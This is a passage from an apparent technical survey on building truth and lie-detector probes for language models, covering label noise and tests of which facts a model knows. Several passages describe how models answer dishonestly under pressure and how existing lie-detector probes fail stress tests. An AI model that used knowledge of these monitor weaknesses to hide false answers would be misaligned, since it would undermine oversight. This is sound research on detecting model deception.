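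Plain logistic regression has no such guarantee. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that even a little random label noise can reduce a linear classifier of this type to guessing on data it could otherwise separate perfectly. Van Rooyen and colleagues tried their example with a support vector machine, which has the same weakness. Its error rate was 15% with 10% of the labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped, while a classifier based on the difference of averages made no errors in either case.

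The example is contrived, and it no longer works if the classifier can set its own threshold. The practical concern is that a logistic probe can fit the wrong labels in its training set along with the right ones. Strong regularization, which penalizes large weights, remedies this by pushing the probe towards the mean-difference direction. Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects the mean difference for correlations in the data, is also safe because random label noise only rescales it.

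Beliefs are unlikely to go wrong at the same rate for every kind of statement, though. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the chance of a wrong label vary from one example to another. They show that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\rho_{\max}}$$

times its excess error on noisy ones, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest error rate for any example. Among the statements in the running example on which the model has a belief, the average error rate is $m/(k+m) = 0.125$. If it were the same for all of them, the factor would be 1.33. At an error rate of 0.4 it is 5, and at one half the guarantee disappears.

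Unknown statements have an error rate of one half. This does no harm when the probe reads those statements, because the model has no belief about them to recover. Misbelieved statements are more of a problem because they can cluster. The model misjudged 70 of the 100 quotations in the earlier example, so the error rate for those quotations is 0.7. The guarantee fails for them even if the dataset's average error rate is tiny.

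Menon and colleagues also show that label noise preserves the ranking if errors are most common where the right answer is least certain and become rarer as certainty increases. Ignorance roughly fits this pattern, since its labels are random where the model is undecided, but false beliefs don't, because the model can be very confident and wrong. The guarantees also require a classifier flexible enough to represent the best solution, which a linear probe may not be. Fitting the noisy labels for one group of statements can then make the probe worse on the others.

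### Why unknown facts are not random noise

Most of the reassuring results hold only if $\delta$ is zero or close to it, and there is good reason to doubt that it is for real datasets. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), natural text mixes truth up with style, with what is typical of a topic, and with how often things appear. The paper avoids this by using an artificial world in which every subject has one correct attribute and false statements replace it with another chosen at random. Statements about real cities and medicines aren't guaranteed to have this structure.

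The obvious candidate for $\delta$ is plausibility, meaning the probability the model gives the text. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement was true and the log probability Llama 2 70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. When the statements contained "not", it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

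They also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tended to be false. So a linear probe can read likelihood from the activations, and likelihood isn't the same as truth. These correlations don't measure $\delta$, however, because the models very likely knew most of these facts, and a model that knows where Paris is will give "France" a high probability.

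The effect of plausibility on the probe also depends on its direction. If it lay along $\Delta$, it would only make $w$ longer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes a probe that separates falsehoods people believed in some historical period from falsehoods they didn't. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. If the same is true of plausibility among unknown statements, it will tilt the probe.

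Filtering would remove this tilt, but not all of the influence of plausibility. Even among known statements, the true ones are usually the more likely text, so $\Delta$ itself may contain some plausibility. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing linear probes on data in which a false answer was more likely than a true one, because the prompt included example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. In two further tests, the false answer was the one that followed a formatting instruction or matched the private belief of a character the model was playing. Each of these probes failed at least one of the three tests, and many strongly tracked likelihood or compliance with instructions. A probe trained on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction,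 passed all three. Choosing suitable training examples can therefore matter as much for reducing the influence of plausibility as removing unknown facts.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against treating unknown facts as random noise. Luo and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in the answers that 12 models gave to questions from four datasets. They then blocked the key words of each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", from passing information to any later token. This changed some of the probes' predictions, which they call question-anchored, and barely affected the rest, which they call answer-anchored. The answer-anchored predictions also stayed much the same when they ran the model on its answer alone, so these predictions must depend on something in the answer itself.

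When the verdict was question-anchored, the models' answers were more often right and tended to concern well-known people and places. Answer-anchored verdicts were more common for rare facts. Part of this link between verdict type and knowledge could come from how the groups were defined. If a probe tends to output "wrong" whenever it gets no information from the question, its "right" verdicts will flip most often, and right answers are mostly about well-known things. But another experiment used only correct answers and swapped in key words from a different question. Both kinds of verdict still appeared, and the question-anchored ones changed far more often.

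The two groups also differ in their activations. A probe could predict which kind of verdict an answer would get with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93, depending on the model and dataset. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a separate error probe for each group and weighted the two by the group an answer seemed to belong to. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this raised AUROC by 2 to 4 points over a single probe. Combining two ordinary probes in the same way helped less and sometimes hurt, and weighting the specialised probes at random was worse than using one probe.

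The wording of an answer seems to carry some evidence about whether it is right, even when the model doesn't know the fact. This would give a second probe something to learn from unknown facts, which it wouldn't have if they only added random noise. In the noise model, this evidence is part of $\delta$, and a single linear probe trained on all the data has to blend it with $\Delta$. But the experiments used the models' own answers, so they don't show how large $\delta$ is for statements that a researcher writes and balances.

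## Testing which facts the model knows

The calculations above took the shares of known, unknown and misbelieved statements as given. Researchers have to estimate those shares by testing the model, and the test is hard to check because nobody has a list of what a model knows. Some tests count lucky guesses as knowledge. Others miss facts that the model has stored but doesn't produce when asked. A researcher who keeps only the known statements can tolerate losing some of them, but one who also wants a clean set of unknown statements can't, because the missed facts would end up in that set.

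### Choosing easy facts in advance

Researchers can skip the test by picking facts so common that any competent model should have learned them, as Marks and Tegmark did, and assuming that the model knows them all. This takes no computing time, and the same statements work for every model they want to compare.

Easy facts may also make better training data than hard ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on simple factual statements and the other on 70% of the questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from anatomy to US history. The probe trained on simple facts generally had the higher AUROC on MMLU, even though the other was trained on the same kind of question. Perhaps the model didn't know many of the exam answers, which would make their labels noisy. But exam questions are also longer and often need reasoning,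 so noise may not be the whole explanation.

Which facts are "easy" depends on the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes on Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.59 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Either the smallest model doesn't know most of these facts or the probe can't read what it knows, and we can't tell which without a separate test of knowledge.

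Large models can also fail to reliably produce popular facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured their popularity by page views. To pass the test for a fact, a model had to answer four differently worded questions about it. Google's Gemini-3-Pro passed for 63% of the facts it had stored from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 85% of those from the most-viewed fifth.

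### Repeated open-ended answers

The most common test asks the model a question and checks whether it gives the right answer every time. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, use this procedure to build training data for error detectors:

1. Put three example questions with correct answers before the real question, so that the model replies in the right format.
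2. Generate one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.
3. Generate five more answers by sampling at temperature 0.5. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, and a temperature below 1 favors the likelier tokens.
4. Stop each answer after five tokens and look for an exact match to the reference answer.
5. If all six answers are correct, count the fact as known. If none is, count it as unknown. Set the rest aside.

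On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B knew 15,829 answers and didn't know 7,356. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, it knew 7,038 and didn't know 14,739.

The outer groups include some facts that the model answers inconsistently. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 90% of samples. Greedy decoding will probably get it right too, but all five samples are right only $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the time, so the test often sets this fact aside. If the model gives the right answer in 10% of samples, greedy decoding will probably get it wrong, and the test labels the fact unknown 59% of the time. The "unknown" group therefore includes some facts that the model sometimes gets right. There may not be many of them, since only about 5% of questions fell into the middle group in a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. But the small middle group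 also means that the samples mostly agree, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent attempts would.

In that trial, Simhi and colleagues varied the example questions, the temperature, and the number and length of the answers. On average, a pair of settings put 92% to 94% of the questions in the same group. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when one of the settings had no example questions. The test is therefore fairly stable, but this doesn't show that it's accurate, because every setting used the same exact-match rule.

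Exact matching can miss many correct answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. They estimated that exact matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. For example, it rejects "Volvo" when the reference is "Volvo Buses". Searching for the reference anywhere in the answer accepts more answers, but it still rejects "Volvo" here. These misses make the known group smaller, which does little harm, but they also put known facts in the unknown group.

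#### Degrees of knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduce a finer version of the test, called SliCK, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different random examples and generated one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 from each prompt. That is 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million for the dataset. The table gives their four grades and the share of questions in each for Google's PaLM 2-S.

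| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

This model counts as knowing 24%, 47% or 64% of the same facts, depending on the cutoff. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same grades with 20 prompts. In its data, 47% of facts were HighlyKnown, and the model answered 84% correctly at least once. A report that a probe was trained "on known facts" therefore means little unless it also gives the cutoff.

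A lenient cutoff also counts some guesses as knowledge. One WeaklyKnown question is about Scott McGrew's occupation. The answer is "journalist", but the model's samples also included "musician". With 160 samples and few common professions, a model could easily get this right without knowing anything about McGrew. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) uses question types with a huge number of possible answers, such as whom a person married or who wrote a book, so a lucky guess is much less likely.

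To check the grades, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S further on questions from the same dataset and tested it on others. When they stopped training at the best point, it answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly and fewer than 2% of the Unknown ones. When they graded with fewer than ten prompts, more facts that the model knew ended up in the Unknown group. The grades evidently predict what the model will answer later, but if the model has stored a fact and never produces it, the fact would be graded Unknown and this check would not catch the mistake.

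#### Passing under one prompt and failing under another

Simhi and colleagues also used different prompts to re-ask the questions that the three models supposedly knew. When the prompt had one example and an instruction to give accurate, factual answers, the models missed 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA answers and 8% to 12% of the Natural Questions answers. When the prompt had three examples with wrong answers, they missed 11% to 24%.

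The division is still useful because the two groups differ, although "known" means known under a particular prompt. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of problems in the text, the models recovered between 9% and 51% of the known answers they had missed. The same instruction raised accuracy on the unknown questions by at most 3.2 percentage points.

#### Repeating the filter for each model

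A list of known facts for one model doesn't transfer well to another. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models by dividing the number of questions that both know by the number that at least one of them knows. This overlap was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. If two models know equally many questions and their overlap is $J$, then the share of one model's known questions that the other also knows is

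$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

which is 89% for TriviaQA and 75% for Natural Questions. Someone who reuses another model's list of known Natural Questions would therefore get a training set in which a quarter of the facts fail the test for the new model. Some of that difference is noise, since even a single model's questions change groups when the settings change. But it is large enough that researchers should repeat the filter for each model.

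### Repeated yes/no verdicts

A researcher can show the model a complete statement and ask several times whether it is true, instead of asking the model to supply the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues do something similar, sampling five answers to each yes/no question at temperature 1 with the default assistant prompt. A statement counts as known if every verdict is correct and as misbelieved if every verdict is wrong.

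This test is closer to what a truth probe does with a given statement, because the model only has to recognise the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that recognition can be easier than recall. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but fail when the question names the venue and asks for the band. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of questions in the original direction and 74% of the reversed ones. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were easier than the original ones for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four. An open-ended test can therefore exclude facts that the model would recognise in a statement.

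The drawback is that a statement can pass because the model guessed correctly. If the model has a chance $q$ of giving the right verdict on a statement it doesn't know, independently each time, the statement passes five tests with probability $q^5$, which is $1/32$ for a coin flip. But if the model repeats its first guess every time, the statement passes half the time, and adding more tests doesn't help.

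Real models probably fall between these extremes. As an example, suppose $q$ differs from statement to statement and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average chance of passing is then

$$\int_0^1 q^5\,dq = \frac{1}{6}$$

Asking 20 times would reduce this to $1/21$, which is still more than the $1/32$ for five coin flips.

The table applies this to 1,000 statements from the running example. The model knows 700 of them, misbelieves 100 and has no information about 200. The table assumes that the test always classifies known and misbelieved statements correctly.

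| How the model guesses | Chance that an unknown statement passes | Guesses among statements classed as known | Guesses among statements classed as misbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new coin flip each time | 3% | 6 of 706 (1%) | 6 of 106 (6%) |
| A different leaning for each statement | 17% | 33 of 733 (5%) | 33 of 133 (25%) |
| The same guess every time | 50% | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

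The last column is more worrying than the one before it. Guesses are as likely to be wrong every time as right every time, but there are far fewer misbelieved statements than known ones, so the same number of guesses makes up a larger share of the apparent false beliefs. In the worst case, half of the apparent false beliefs are guesses. Studying false beliefs therefore requires a stricter test than only removing them.

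Guesses can also favor one class. A model might answer "no" to any statement containing an unfamiliar name. All 100 false unknown statements would then pass and all 100 true ones would fail. After filtering, unknown statements would make up 22% of the false class and none of the true class, and this kind of imbalance tilts a probe towards familiarity. Testing a true and a false version of each fact, and keeping the fact only if the model gets both right, partly fixes this. A model that always answers "no" fails this test, but one that accepts whichever version sounds more plausible still passes whenever that version is true.

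### The probability assigned to "true"

Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score in 2022 that makes repeated sampling unnecessary. They called it P(True). In the version that Haller and colleagues use, the prompt contains six solved examples and then the statement, followed by a question asking whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The researcher reads off the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that the model gives to the two letters as the next token, and computes

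$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

P(True) gives a graded score in one pass through the model, so a researcher can set two thresholds and label everything between them unknown. It also separates true statements from false ones well when the statements are easy. On Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, P(True) from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96.

The spam filter that Tyagi and Heimersheim use works on the same principle, but with a single cutoff at equal probability. They suggest a stricter version that requires the difference between the two words' scores to exceed some margin $\delta$. These scores, called logits, are on a logarithmic scale, so for this type of question a difference of $d$ corresponds to

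$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

A margin of 2 would therefore keep only statements with a probability above 0.88 or below 0.12. This would remove statements on which the model is uncertain, but not its confident guesses.

A high score for a true statement is evidence of knowledge only if false statements about the same subject score lower. In an example from *Inside-Out*, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B assigned a P(True) of 0.98 to "Volvo Buses", the correct answer, but also 0.98 to "BMW Group" and 0.94 to "BMW". It assigned Stellantis, another vehicle maker, a score close to 0, so it didn't score every company highly, but its scores didn't distinguish Volvo from BMW.

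Gekhman, Yona and colleagues compared P(True) with SliCK for finding unknown facts. They chose cutoffs at which the two methods classed similar shares of the test questions as unknown. After further training, the model answered many more of the questions that P(True) had classed as unknown than of those SliCK had. By this standard SliCK finds unknown facts more reliably, although they call the comparison preliminary. The comparison also favors SliCK, which is based on the model's answers, because it tests how well each method predicts what the model will say. For all three models in *Inside-Out*, P(True) was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the probability of generating the answer was.

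### Follow-up verification questions

A model may give a wrong answer even though it knows facts that rule it out. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, look for such cases with follow-up questions. If the model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, they ask it separately where Clinton was born and what her profession is. They keep a wrong answer only if the replies contradict the conditions in the original question, and a right answer only if all the replies are correct.

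Asking follow-up questions checks for knowledge without asking the model to judge its own answer, which is useful if its first answer would bias that judgment. It also splits a claim with several conditions into parts that are easier to test. However, writing the questions takes extra work, and the model may know the original fact but get a follow-up question wrong.

The rule for wrong answers is also less strict than the rule for right answers. A model that doesn't know where someone was born will still name a city, probably not New York. That reply contradicts the original question, so the wrong answer passes the test. A right answer passes only if the follow-up replies are correct. A researcher who uses this test to filter a truth dataset should require correct replies for false statements too. Otherwise the false class will contain more unknown facts than the true class.

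### Invented entities

No test can prove that a model doesn't know a real fact, but a researcher can make up a subject that the model can't have read about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with invented cities. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) combines 100 ordinary factual questions with 100 that have no correct answer, about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, future events and fabricated citations. The "unknown" labels are correct by construction for every model, so researchers don't have to repeat the filter for each one.

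Statements about invented subjects can show how often a model's guesses pass another test for knowledge, though they can't show what the model does know. Suppose a researcher runs the five-verdict test on invented statements and the model gives the same verdict all five times on a share $c$ of them. If the model guesses the same way on real statements it doesn't know, and its guesses are unrelated to the truth, then about $c/2$ of those statements will pass as known and another $c/2$ will look like statements the model is wrong about. If each verdict is a coin flip, $c$ is $1/16$ and the false-pass rate is $1/32$, as above. If the model always repeats its guess, $c$ is 1 and the rate is one half.

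The weak point is that a model may not treat invented and obscure names alike. It might reject every statement about "Staakess" because the name resembles no place name in its training data, but make a plausible guess about a real village. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues considered using fake facts as their unknown examples but decided against it because they worried that such facts might behave differently from real ones.

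### What tests based on answers miss

All of the tests above rely on the model's output. *Inside-Out* asks whether models store facts that their outputs don't reveal. Its measure of knowledge, the share of answer pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one, works for outputs and activations alike. If $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to a question $q$, and $S$ is the method for scoring answers, the measure is

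$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the right answer scores higher than the wrong one and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages $K_q$ over different wordings of the question. A model knows a fact perfectly if the method ranks every pair correctly for every wording.

The Volvo example had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them put three pairs in the correct order, and ranking them by P(True) put five. A linear probe on the activations ranked all eight correctly, so by this definition the model knew who made the bus, although the other two measures didn't show it.

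Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. Averaged over models and question types, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best score from the model's output. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

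Some of this knowledge was very hard to get out of the model. For about 7% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. A test that samples six or even 170 answers would almost certainly classify these facts as unknown.

#### How Gekhman and colleagues chose their training questions

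Gekhman and colleagues chose the probe's training questions with an answer-based filter, the knowledge-aware probing described earlier. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They describe this as training "mostly" on questions the model knew, because one correct answer doesn't prove knowledge. To get wrong answers, they took 200 more samples per question at temperature 2, which makes unlikely answers more common, and picked one of the wrong ones at random. This gave 500 questions for each of the four question types. They didn't filter the test questions this way, so the probe could find knowledge that greedy decoding missed. They didn't test whether the filter improved the probe.

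Answer likelihood can't explain the main result, even though the probe might have learned to detect it from training data in which the right answers came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from high-temperature sampling. Ranking the answers by likelihood worked less well than ranking them with the probe, and the probe sometimes put an answer first that the model almost never generates.

Using such a probe as the knowledge test for a new truth probe would be circular. The test would keep the statements that one linear probe already classifies correctly, so a second linear probe would score well on them even if the test had not measured knowledge. Filters based on answers may miss many facts the model knows, but they are independent of the activations that the new probe will read.

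#### Stored facts that the model can't recall

Outputs alone also provide evidence that models store more facts than they usually output. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), when a model's greedy answer is wrong, the right answer can still be present but very unlikely. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made them reliable without teaching it new facts.

Calderon and colleagues separate storage from recall with two tests. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one prompt that gives the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and has the model either fill in the fact or answer a question about it. A fact counts as known only if the model can answer all four questions about it without the passage. The model succeeds on a prompt or question if more than half of its gradable responses, out of eight, are correct. The strongest models,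 such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When models generated intermediate reasoning before answering, they could recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

These models have some usable information about most of the facts they fail to give in an open-ended test, so those facts don't count as unknown here. Wikipedia is a favorable case, though, and small models stored far fewer of the facts. Gemma 3 1B failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27B version. Many truth-probe studies use models at the smaller end of this range, for which a failed test is better evidence that the model lacks the information.

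These results also suggest that a knowledge test should match the conditions under which the probe is used. When a probe reads the activation at the end of a short statement, the model has produced no intermediate reasoning and seen no helpful passage. If the model can retrieve the fact only with one of those aids, the activation may contain no information about whether the statement is true. A test that allows these aids would therefore class too many statements as known.

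### How wording changes the result

Haller and colleagues tested whether a model that can tell true statements from false ones can still do so when the statements take a different form. They changed statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to sound like Yoda, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They used ten models and measured how unfamiliar each altered dataset was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text low probability. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a low score couldn't come from training on one wording and testing on another.

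In most models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less familiar. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, P(True) deteriorated faster than the probes. Translation reduced performance more than its effect on perplexity would suggest. Negation lowered the AUROC of P(True) but did not affect the retrained probes.

Haller and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The AUROC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell at least as quickly when the wording changed. So even after this filtering, the data may include statements for which the model's knowledge depends on the exact wording.

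The problem is more serious for some models than others. Gemma 3 4B barely deteriorated on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, while Llama 3.1 70B deteriorated most. The changes were also artificial. A typo in "Bissau" can remove the information that identifies the city, so a model may fail to recognise the name even if it knows where Bissau is. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases because they are difficult to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

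Calderon and colleagues compared two versions of each question, one close to the Wikipedia text and the other in more natural language. In 104 statistical comparisons across 13 models, they found no significant difference between the two versions. This suggests that the choice of version has little effect on average scores, but it doesn't show that the same facts pass with both wordings. If 5% of facts passed only with the first version and another 5% only with the second, the averages would be identical.

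It is safest to test the model's knowledge with the same wording as the probe data, and to add a few natural alternatives to catch facts that the model gets right only with certain wordings. Tyagi and Heimersheim use several prompts in their test of dishonest answers. They first ask neutral questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then apply pressure, for instance by mentioning a boss who gives a different year. They train on the dishonest reply only if the model answered the neutral questions correctly.

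## Keeping, dropping, relabeling or separating statements the model does not know

After testing what a model knows, a researcher has to decide what to do with the statements that failed the test. The options are to keep them with their world-truth labels, drop them, relabel them with the model's own true-or-false answers, or put the unknown ones in a separate class.

Suppose a dataset contains a true and a false version of each of 1,000 facts. The model knows 600 of the facts, has no information about the other 400, and holds no false beliefs about any of them. When it doesn't know a fact, it outputs "true" for both versions. The table shows what the probe would train on under each choice.

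| Choice | "True" class | "False" class | Separate class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 known, 400 unknown | 600 known, 400 unknown | none |
| Drop each statement the model gets wrong | 600 known, 400 unknown | 600 known | none |
| Drop both versions of a fact if the model gets either wrong | 600 known | 600 known | none |
| Relabel with the model's verdicts | 600 known, 800 unknown | 600 known | none |
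| Give unknown statements a third class | 600 known | 600 known | 800 unknown |

### Keeping everything with world labels

In a balanced dataset, world labels split the unknown statements evenly between the two classes, so a statement's unfamiliarity doesn't help the probe predict its label. By the earlier formula, these statements weaken the mean-difference direction, and they tilt it only if the true and false ones differ on average. Statements the model is wrong about weaken the direction more, because their labels contradict the model's belief.

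Using only easy facts keeps both groups small, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Obscure facts would help to separate them, since they are true without being commonly believed, but they are also the facts a model is least likely to know.

### Dropping statements that fail the test

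A perfect filter leaves only statements the model knows. The training data then contains no cases where the model is wrong, so nothing in training pushes the probe to track the model's beliefs rather than the truth. It also contains no cases where the model is ignorant, so the probe's scores for unfamiliar statements are a side effect of how it fits the known ones.

Worse, real filters can remove uncertain examples from only one class. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that their spam filter admits emails on which the model is highly uncertain. If the model leans slightly towards "Yes" when uncertain, the filter keeps the uncertain spam emails and drops the uncertain normal ones.

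The example at the start of this section is an extreme version. The model outputs "true" for all 800 unknown statements. This happens to be correct for the 400 true ones, which the filter keeps, and wrong for the 400 false ones, which it drops. That leaves 1,000 true statements, 400 of them unknown, and 600 false statements, all known. Every unknown statement left in the training set is labeled "true", so the probe can learn to classify unfamiliar statements as true.

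The formula for unevenly split unknown statements shows how much this matters. With $u_T = 0.4$ and $u_F = 0$, the mean-difference direction is

$$w = 0.8\,\Delta + 0.4\,(\nu - c)$$

where $\Delta$ is the belief direction and $\nu - c$ points from the midpoint of the known statements to the average unfamiliar one. If these two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the probe tilts 27° towards unfamiliarity. The average unfamiliar statement then gets the same score as the average known truth. Without any filter, it would have landed exactly on the threshold.

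Testing the probe on held-out statements from the same filtered set won't reveal the problem. Suppose a probe classifies every known statement correctly and labels every unfamiliar one true. It scores 100% on the filtered data but 80% on the original 2,000 statements, because it labels all 400 unfamiliar falsehoods true. Even a classifier that detects only unfamiliarity has an AUROC of 0.70 on the filtered data, compared with 0.50 on the original.

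Making the classes the same size doesn't help either. If the researcher randomly discards 400 of the 1,000 true statements, about 240 of the remaining 600 are still unknown, while the false class still has none. Giving the smaller class more weight in training also leaves all the unknown statements in the true class.

#### How real models answer when they don't know

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked 16 models to classify statements as true, false or neither, and their results give some idea of how biased a real filter might be. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly classified 54% of the true statements about what a drug treats and 93% of the false ones. A filter that kept only the correctly classified statements would discard almost half of the true ones and very few of the false ones.

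We can estimate how many guesses would pass if we assume that all of the model's errors are guesses and none are false beliefs. If the model knows a share $k$ of the statements and says "true" to a share $t$ of the others, then

$$k + (1-k)\,t = 0.54, \qquad k + (1-k)(1-t) = 0.93$$

The solution is $k = 0.47$ and $t = 0.13$. About half of the false statements that pass would be guesses, compared with 13% of the true ones. A probe trained on these statements could learn to treat unfamiliar ones as false, the reverse of the lesson in the example.

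Other models show the opposite pattern. Gemma-2-9B-it correctly judged 87% of the true drug statements and 75% of the false ones. The same calculation estimates that guesses make up 29% of the true statements that pass the filter and 17% of the false ones. A researcher who uses the same filter to compare probes across models could therefore bias them in opposite directions.

#### Testing both versions of a fact

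The paired test fixes this by keeping a fact only if the model gets both versions right. In the example, the model says "true" to both versions of each unknown fact, so it gets one wrong and the test drops both. This leaves 600 true and 600 false statements, all of which the model knows.

A model that guesses each answer at random still passes both tests for a quarter of the facts it doesn't know. But each of those facts adds one unknown statement to the true class and one to the false class, so familiarity can't predict the label. Pairing doesn't remove the influence of plausibility, however.

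*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) builds data in this way for experiments that alter a model's activations. It starts from 1,208 true facts and adds a false counterpart to each, with the same subject, relation and sentence template but a different final attribute. It then restricts the set to "clean-correct pairs" separately for each of four models, so each model has a different subset. Both versions of a fact go into either the training data or the test data, so that a probe isn't trained on one version and tested on the other.

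Filtering in pairs keeps the classes equal within every topic, but it can change the mix of topics. Suppose a dataset has 500 facts about cities, of which the model knows 90%, and 500 about drugs, of which it knows 30%. After filtering, 450 of the 600 remaining pairs are about cities. The researcher can rebalance by sampling 150 of the city pairs or by giving each drug pair three times the weight.

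Emails don't come in true and false versions, so Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest presenting each one twice, once with the claim that it is spam and once with the claim that it isn't. They would train a probe on the difference between the two activations and use its score as the filter. They haven't yet tried this. Taking the difference should cancel any general tendency the model has to agree, but the filter would then depend on another probe.

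Filtering statements by what a model knows doesn't help when the model knows almost nothing. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) filtered data for fine-tuning rather than probing, keeping only the claims that each model classified correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion. The smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, was close to random guessing, and the paper suggests that this explains its unexpected behavior after training, since lucky guesses would make the filter useless. Researchers should therefore check the pass rate first. If about half of a balanced set of yes/no statements passes, the model may not know any of them.

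### Replacing world labels with the model's verdicts

Relabeling makes statements the model gets wrong useful for training a belief probe. If the model outputs that Obama was born in Chicago, the statement "Obama was born in Chicago" is labeled "true", which gives the training set a case where truth and belief differ. Keeping the original label would misstate the model's belief, and dropping the statement would remove the case from the training set.

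Relabeling is weakest on statements the model does not know, because a forced verdict on them isn't a belief. In the example, relabeling puts all 800 of them in the "true" class, and the probe then tilts 39° towards unfamiliarity, compared with 27° after the biased filter. The tilt is larger because relabeling marks the unfamiliar falsehoods as "true", while the filter removed them.

It is therefore safer to relabel only the statements that the model clearly accepts or rejects. Testing both versions of a fact also helps identify these statements. If the model accepts one version and rejects the other, the researcher can use both verdicts as labels. If it gives both versions the same verdict, the researcher leaves the fact unlabeled.

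Testing a model on a true and a false version of a statement reveals a misbelief only if the false version contains what the model believes. Suppose the two versions say that Obama was born in Honolulu and in Boston. A model that believes he was born in Chicago will reject both and appear to have no view. The researcher can avoid this by first asking the model where Obama was born and using its wrong answer in the false version.

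#### When the probe learns how the model will answer

Verdict labels carry another risk if the probe reads the activation just before the model answers. If "Yes" always means that the model judges something correct, the probe can predict the label by detecting that the model is about to write "Yes", without detecting the judgment itself.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets covering mathematics, science, exam subjects and trivia. They then showed each model its own answer and asked, "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." In most experiments they labeled the answers using the benchmark's answer key, but in one they used the model's own verdicts.

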